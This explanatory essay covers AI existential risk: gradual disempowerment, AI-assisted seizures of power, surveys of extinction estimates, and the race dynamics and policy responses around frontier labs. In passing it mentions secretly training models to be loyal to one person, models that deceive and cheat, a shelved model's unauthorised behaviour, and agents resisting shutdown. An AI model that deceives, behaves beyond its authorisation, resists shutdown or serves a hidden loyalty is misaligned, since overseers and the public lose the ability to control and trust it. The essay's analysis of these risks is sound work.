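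Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments can't be counted on to fix what markets get wrong, because problems in the economy and in government reinforce each other. Companies can spend their AI profits on lobbying. If the government supports people who no longer earn wages, citizens come to depend on it at the same time as it stops depending on them.

In the milder version of this future, people are rich but decide very little. In the worse one, people eventually can't afford necessities because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

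The step from losing influence to losing necessities is the hardest to believe. If the economy grew twentyfold, a twentieth of it could keep everyone at today's average standard of living. But somebody would have to choose to spend that twentieth on people, and the argument is that those in charge would no longer need to.

### Lessons from oil

Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Several Gulf monarchies pay for generous public services and well-paid government jobs, tax their citizens very little and don't let them choose their rulers. Oil revenue also buys the loyalty of the army and powerful families.

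Norway is the best-known counter-example. When it found oil in 1969, it already had a long-established parliament, strong unions and an honest civil service. It remains one of the most democratic countries in the world, saves its oil revenue in a public fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund a year. Botswana has depended heavily on diamonds since the 1970s and has held regular elections the whole time. In 2024, its ruling party lost an election after 58 years in power and left office peacefully.

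The statistical evidence is mixed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found in 2011 that oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Other political scientists, including Michael Ross, find that oil has helped dictators stay in power since about 1980.

Good institutions seem able to survive a windfall if they exist before it arrives, which is encouraging for countries that are already democracies. But Norway's government still needs its citizens to teach classes and patrol the border, even though oil money can replace some of their taxes. AGI with capable robots could do both jobs, so Norway's experience is a test of only part of the argument.

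Alaska shows what might happen to the payments that AI companies propose. Since 1982, the state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. When oil revenue collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 dividend by about half. In 2018 Alaskans elected a governor who promised to restore it in full, but most payments since then have been smaller than the old formula would have provided. Alaskans have jobs, votes and other sources of income. A similar cut would hurt people with no other income much more, and they would have less to bargain with.

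### A small group with loyal machines

Seizing a country has always required many helpers, and they can refuse orders that an AI system trained to obey would carry out. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners planned to have elite troops storm the Russian parliament, but officers refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described in 2025 how a small group might use AI to take power. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that answer only to that leader. An employee of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to that employee, and the army might later adopt those models. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. Amodei has written that AI companies are among the groups that might try to seize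 power.

Alignment in the usual sense does not solve this problem, because an aspiring dictator would want a system that does exactly what its user wants.

Dictatorships are usually not existential catastrophes, because they end. Spain and Chile, for example, became democracies again. To last indefinitely, a regime would have to survive its founder's death, splits among his allies, popular revolt and foreign rivals. AI could help it prevent revolt and disloyalty, since machines could watch everyone and enforce orders without tiring or changing sides. How AI would help against rivals that also have it is less clear, unless one group had a very large lead.

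Some experts consider the early stages of this fairly likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same.

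### Objections

One objection is that people will keep legal control, since AI systems can't vote or own property, company directors answer to shareholders, and governments have to win elections. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this control can become a formality, as when a minister signs laws that AI has drafted and only AI can explain. Owners still have real power if the AI follows their instructions, but this protects only a minority, because the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of the shares that households hold. Everyone else would have to rely mainly on the vote.

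Another objection is that societies fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that stories of gradual disempowerment contain only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition, although history is full of strikes, mass movements and sudden reversals. Governments have already shown that they can intervene. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

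This is a good reason to doubt that the slide would be smooth. But a strike only works against an employer who needs workers, so people probably have to resist before they lose their bargaining power. Jedlička doesn't find the prospect of conflict reassuring either. He thinks the struggles people start because they expect AGI could be among the most consequential disruptions.

A third complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as fraud and discrimination. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with about 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it, but no less worried about immediate harms, which still concerned them more. This answers the complaint for the public, but legislatures have limited time, and a law about extinction may still displace one about fraud.

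### Who holds these fears, and how strongly

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* names Sam Altman, Anthropic's Daniela Amodei and Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim among the signatories. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed both statements. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign the second.

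The subject became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before 2030. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, backed him and gave his own estimate. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Hinton then told the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

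Some insiders give much higher numbers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Others prefer not to give a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

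These people are not a representative sample. Irving's estimate comes from interviews with current and former AI company staff by Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that Palisade admits safety researchers are over-represented.

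AI Impacts, a research group, surveys a much broader sample. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the group's latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts invited people who had published at six leading AI venues and analysed 1,580 responses. The median answer to its main question about the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18%. About a quarter of respondents gave at least 25%.

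Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to reply. But researchers at the leading companies were probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. More respondents chose the spread of false information (83%) and large-scale manipulation of public opinion (77%) as concerns for the next thirty years than chose powerful AI with badly set goals (46%).

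The table compares these estimates with two more expert surveys. The Delphi study is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to answer in three rounds. Its figure comes from NDTV's report.

| Who | What would happen | When, and on what condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
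| Geoffrey Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% "not unreasonable" |
| Geoffrey Irving | Human extinction | No date given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Dario Amodei (2025) | Things go "really, really badly" | No date given | 25% |
| Elon Musk (2025) | "Annihilation" | No date given | About 20% |
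| AI Impacts survey, median | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date given | 10% |
| Delphi study | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, median expert | AI causes the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2100, if progress is rapid | 10% |
| The same experts | The same | By 2100, if progress is slow | 2% |

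### What a 10% chance of extinction means

Five rows of the table show 10% or slightly more, but they describe different things. A million deaths would be a terrible disaster but nowhere near extinction. Even losing a tenth of humanity, over 800 million people, would not be existential if the rest recovered. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure could also be too low as an estimate of existential risk, because it leaves out futures in which nobody dies but people permanently lose control.

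The period a risk estimate covers also matters. A 10% risk in every decade would add up to more than 50% by 2100, so Hubinger may be much more pessimistic than a researcher who says 10% with no date, unless he expects most of the danger to come in the next decade. *What is existential security*, a post about Ord's ideas, points out that even a low yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually if it stays constant. At one in a thousand per year, the chance of a catastrophe within a thousand years is 63%.

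Bostrom treats probabilities like these as the confidence that a reasonable person should have, given the evidence. None of them is a frequency, like the share of drivers who crash each year, because there are no past cases of superintelligence to count. Similarly, you can't call a cave safe if you don't know whether there is a hungry lion inside, even though the lion is either there or not.

Estimates of the chance that AI will kill everyone are hard to check. Hubinger's could still have been reasonable if everyone is alive in 2036, and nobody could confirm it if everyone were dead. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. The same article quotes Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, who doubts that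 AI could easily produce a virus that kills everyone, because every step of making one has to go right.

Khlaaf's objection is a good reason not to treat the 10% figure as a measurement. But it doesn't show that the risk is zero, and people can still test parts of the feared scenario, such as whether agents resist shutdown or help someone make a pathogen.

Small changes in wording also change the answers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked different researchers different versions of the extinction question. The median estimate was 5% for extinction from AI advances in general, but 10% for extinction caused by our inability to control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely. The answer format matters even more. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for odds and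 gave them examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, their median estimate of extinction from AI fell from a few per cent to less than one in a million.

Researchers disagreed widely on the general question in that 2023 survey. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10%, with a much narrower spread. The models have probably learned from published surveys and from what people write about AI, so their answers don't independently confirm the researchers' estimates. Nearly a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters.

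These probabilities are useful mainly as a sign that many informed people take the danger seriously. They can't establish whether the true risk is 2% or 20%. For many decisions the difference doesn't matter, since even a 1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people means 83 million expected deaths, enough to justify a great deal of spending on safety. The difference matters more for deciding whether to give up the possible benefits of AGI.

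### What the public thinks

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than AI experts are. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 17% of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 56% of experts. Pew also found that 64% of the public expected fewer jobs, compared with 39% of experts.

In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for people to control, and 53% that it would destroy humanity. Yet 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. According to NDTV, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 83% of Americans wanted to regulate AI or slow its development.

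The 53% figure is hard to take literally. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the probability that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Their answer was 35%, compared with 62% for the median expert. The two surveys used different samples, and YouGov's question had no deadline, but it would be strange to think that AI will probably destroy humanity and also that it probably won't kill 50 people by 2050. Many of the people who told YouGov that extinction was "somewhat likely" probably meant that AI worries them.

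## Why the companies build what they warn about

The heads of the AI companies say their technology could kill everyone, yet they keep building it. Tobacco and oil companies, by contrast, spent decades playing down the dangers of their products. The AI leaders have a serious argument for continuing, but many critics think money better explains why they do.

### The argument for building AGI

Pieced together from the companies' own documents, the argument has four premises:

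1. Somebody will build AGI, whatever any one company does.
2. AGI is likely to turn out better if cautious people build it.
3. Only companies at the frontier can influence how the others build it.
4. That influence does more good than the extra speed does harm.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman and two colleagues argued that stopping the development of superintelligence would be very hard, because the rewards are so large and building it gets cheaper every year. They wrote that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail. OpenAI had already said in its 2018 Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to have influence, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

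Amodei gives the fullest version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, his essay of 30 November 2026. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, so a careful company can lower it for everyone by setting an example that rivals feel pressure to copy. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the whole field.

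Amodei still believes in building AGI, but he has changed his mind about the pace. In the September essay, he says that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models deceive and cheat often enough to be worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

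His plan in September had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Next, companies and governments in democracies would agree on limits. Those governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In November he also outlined an American law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in research on its successors.

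### The Charter's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's Charter has a more drastic remedy for a race. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

If OpenAI kept this promise, the two companies would have no reason to hurry each other. But OpenAI decides which projects share its values and how close they are to AGI. Amodei said in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one or two years away, and Anthropic's models have since beaten OpenAI's on some broad tests, so one could argue that Anthropic has met the condition. OpenAI could answer that it is just as close. If its president is right that AGI has already arrived, no rival can get there first and the clause has no further use.

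OpenAI came closest to joining forces with a rival in November 2023, when the board that had just fired Altman reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger. Amodei declined. In its statement of 30 November 2026, OpenAI says developers must continue to compete while agreeing on common standards, which falls well short of a promise to stop competing.

### Why a company won't slow down alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. For each outcome, the first number is how good it looks to A's leaders and the second is how good it looks to B's, counting both profit and safety.

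| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Whatever B does, A does better by racing, and the same is true of B. So both companies race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing down together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

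A promise to slow down doesn't help if either company can break it in secret. Suppose they make a deal for a year, and each will go back to racing if it catches the other cheating. A company that cheats for *m* months before being caught gets an average of

(4*m* + 1 × (12 − *m*)) / 12

which is greater than 3 only if *m* is more than 8. If evaluators catch the cheat after one month, it gets 1.25 and would have done better to keep its word. This is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step, and why OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing what other laboratories are doing.

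However, the calculation holds only if a short lead is worth little. If AI systems are improving their successors, a company that cheats for one month might stay ahead for good. Evaluators would then have to spot the forbidden training run before it started, which would require much better access.

Verification also can't help if one company's leaders aren't afraid of the race. If they think the danger is exaggerated, they might rate racing together at 3.5, and they would turn down the deal even with perfect monitoring.

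Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the American government to grant an exemption. In the meantime, lawyers are advising companies on how to make such agreements with less legal risk, as in Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026).

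### Objections to the four premises

The claim that somebody will build AGI anyway is partly self-fulfilling, because each company cites the others. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Common Dreams quotes Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, as saying that China also worries about existential risk and that it is too early to give up on an international agreement.

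Even if others would build AGI anyway, they might take years longer. Amodei says Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind American ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks the American lead is larger in one important respect, because catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. If he is right, a halt at the leading American companies might provide much of the time Amodei wants.

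A ban would need inspections. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. Training a frontier model should be harder to hide than a germ laboratory because it takes many thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, although more efficient methods could make it easier to hide.

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and Mowshowitz wants him to separate the two claims. If Amodei's only objection is that China would keep developing AI, he should support a pause that included China. If he would oppose even that pause, because it would delay cures or because he is confident that AI can be made safe, China isn't the main issue. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how the company would find this out in time.

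The premise about cautious developers has a poor record. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google to build AGI alone, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, so each attempt to make the race safer added another competitor. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic made extinction front-page news, said the industry was gambling with people's lives. Infobae notes that Amodei made nearly the same diagnosis in his September essay a few days later. The main difference, it says, was that he did not commit Anthropic to slowing down alone. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If he is right, a race to match them would not make anyone safe.

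Organizations can have influence without being at the frontier. Amodei himself says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, less powerfully, for companies that aren't leading. METR doesn't build models, yet its reports shape the debate. But METR depends on the companies for access, and a frontier company can offer that access and embarrass its rivals into doing the same. Soon after Anthropic promised to take embedded evaluators, OpenAI did too. According to Mowshowitz, neither company has given evaluators the full access an employee would have, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

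The hardest claim to support is that this influence outweighs the added speed. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such waits using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In its forecast, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by only 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures depend on a speculative model, but even a 126-day delay is far shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for.

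Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, first compared the September proposal to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he corrects the slower speed to 85 km/h. He wants companies to stop completely.

### The charge of hype

The rival explanation is that hope and fear both serve the business. Saying that a product might cure cancer or end the world makes it sound very powerful, which helps the companies raise money. It also makes governments want expert advice on regulating the product from the people who make it.

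The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI is so large that companies can use it to dismiss any other concern. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres wrote in 2024 that developers use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to escape accountability for harms they already cause. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares the companies to empires that justified taking land and labour by claiming a civilising mission. Not all of these critics think that AI leaders are lying, and Hao met many people at OpenAI who believed in the mission almost religiously.

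Altman's principles from April defend OpenAI's purchases of computing power in the name of universal prosperity, an example of how a mission can justify a business plan. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* notes that he presents a choice between power for a few companies and power for the people, which leaves out a third possibility, many competing providers. Under that framing, giving everyone access to ChatGPT counts as decentralising power, even if OpenAI owns the system. OpenAI's November statement partly answers this criticism by supporting a market in which many companies can succeed.

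The charge about regulation comes mostly from the political right and from smaller companies. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November, could easily afford a rule that cost $50 million a year to follow, but a start-up with $100 million would spend half its money on compliance in the first year.

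The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also questions the evaluators' independence. It says that METR, which takes no money from AI companies, gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to that company's president. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. These personal connections don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and METR's account of how much evidence Anthropic removed was unflattering to the company. Accenture's contract gives it a more obvious reason to judge Anthropic leniently.

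But some of what Amodei asks for would hurt Anthropic. He opposes any law that would protect AI companies from being sued if they comply with it, and he wants states to be free to set stricter rules. His proposals also apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would never have to follow them. The proposals would be a heavier burden on a new company trying to reach the frontier.

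*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, argues from the timing of Anthropic's warnings. It points out that Anthropic published its paper on self-improving AI three days after filing confidentially to go public in June, that a new model came out ten days after the September essay, and that the November essay followed the stock-market listing by eleven days. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic releases a model or raises money so often that almost any warning would fall close to one or the other.

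### What the companies have given up

If the leaders believe their warnings, they should sometimes accept a real loss for safety and support the same laws in private as in public. If the warnings are marketing, any sacrifices should be minor or impossible to check, and the companies should drop a promise once keeping it starts to hurt their business. The table lists the main sacrifices of 2026.

| What the company did | What it gave up | Reason for doubt |
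|---|---|---|
| Anthropic held back its Mythos model, February to June | Part of a lead of several months | The estimate of the lead is Amodei's |
| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August | Time on its latest models | The attack on Hugging Face had just embarrassed it |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September | Time, at what it calls "a real competitive cost" | OpenAI has not said what the cost was |
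| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September | A public release planned for October | A misbehaving product could have cost more |
| Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January | At least six weeks | Only Anthropic knows the original schedule |

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that safety concerns can override sales. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns about the model, and the company said it had to weigh the model's abilities against its unauthorised behaviour. Rivals did not pause, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

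OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is some evidence that the warnings are at least partly sincere. But a company that cared only about money might have done the same, for fear of lawsuits or of losing customers, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders would give up a profitable model that endangered only future generations.

Anthropic's latest delay is harder to judge. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to security and safety work, and more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller research projects continue, so Anthropic will make up some of the lost time. Its October prospectus had already listed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. Tech Trenches, which is otherwise scathing, takes this as a sign that the delay is real, because a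 false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise doesn't prove that caution lifts a company's share price, because investors already knew about the delay and index funds had to buy the shares that day. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding the company.

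On the other side, TIME reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The old promise was the company's clearest commitment to put safety ahead of winning, and Anthropic dropped it before anyone had seen the company make a large sacrifice to keep it. But under the payoff table, a sincere company would do the same, because slowing down alone gives it the worst result and lets a rival win. Huge spending on data centres doesn't settle the question either, because both explanations predict it.

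Anthropic's private lobbying is the better test. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been pitching to Congress. As Tech Trenches describes it, the government could only ask a judge to halt a model over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden some state rules. Six weeks later, Amodei publicly asked for stronger federal powers and more freedom for states. Anthropic may have started with what it thought Congress would pass, and a policy lead had said within days that it would change the language on state laws. Still, if the business explanation is right, we would expect a weaker proposal in private.

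The leaders' early statements and work suggest that they did not invent the fear to sell a product they already had. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei was working on AI safety by 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

The leaders of AI companies can be both sincere and self-interested. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, considers Amodei a true believer who also has investors to satisfy. Investors prefer founders who think that AGI is near and that their own company should build it. People who conclude that nobody should build it don't start AI companies, so the people who run them can all be honest without having judged the question fairly. Each premise of their argument also favours the choice that made them rich, which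 is a good reason for someone else to check the premises, though it doesn't prove them false.

### How governments and other companies responded

President Trump rejected the September proposal within two days. In his view, whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*). Garekar (2026) explains in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China. Later that month, Trump signed a voluntary accord with the big AI companies that recommends outside checks, and agreed with China to set up a hotline for AI incidents.

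China's response was also cold. Alberto quotes the state newspaper *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to protect Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. The complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's supply of chips. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, which discusses an earlier version of his plan, argues that a risk this large needs rules that cover more than one group of allies, and suggests starting with a United Nations process on verification. Amodei has compared an agreed limit on AI self-improvement to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and thinks such a limit is just about possible.

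Meta has issued similar warnings but promised less. In November its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people could lose control of superintelligence and that the industry had to leave its "default path". Common Dreams quotes Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, who noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it slow down.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

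Safety legislation is more likely than it was in September because of big Democratic victories in the midterm elections, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. The proposals closest to becoming law would restrict AI chip exports but not slow American companies. Lawmakers are negotiating whether to include them in a defence bill that must pass by the end of the year. Amodei's waiting period has no bill text or sponsor yet, and Trump could veto it.

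OpenAI wants limits on how far superintelligence can exceed people, but it has not proposed a number, a deadline or anyone to enforce them. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a high-level idea and said it was not a natural position for him because he loves technological acceleration.

Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It says it plans to start pretraining the next one in January, or later if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may also lengthen its 14-day wait. For now, only Anthropic decides whether to extend either delay.
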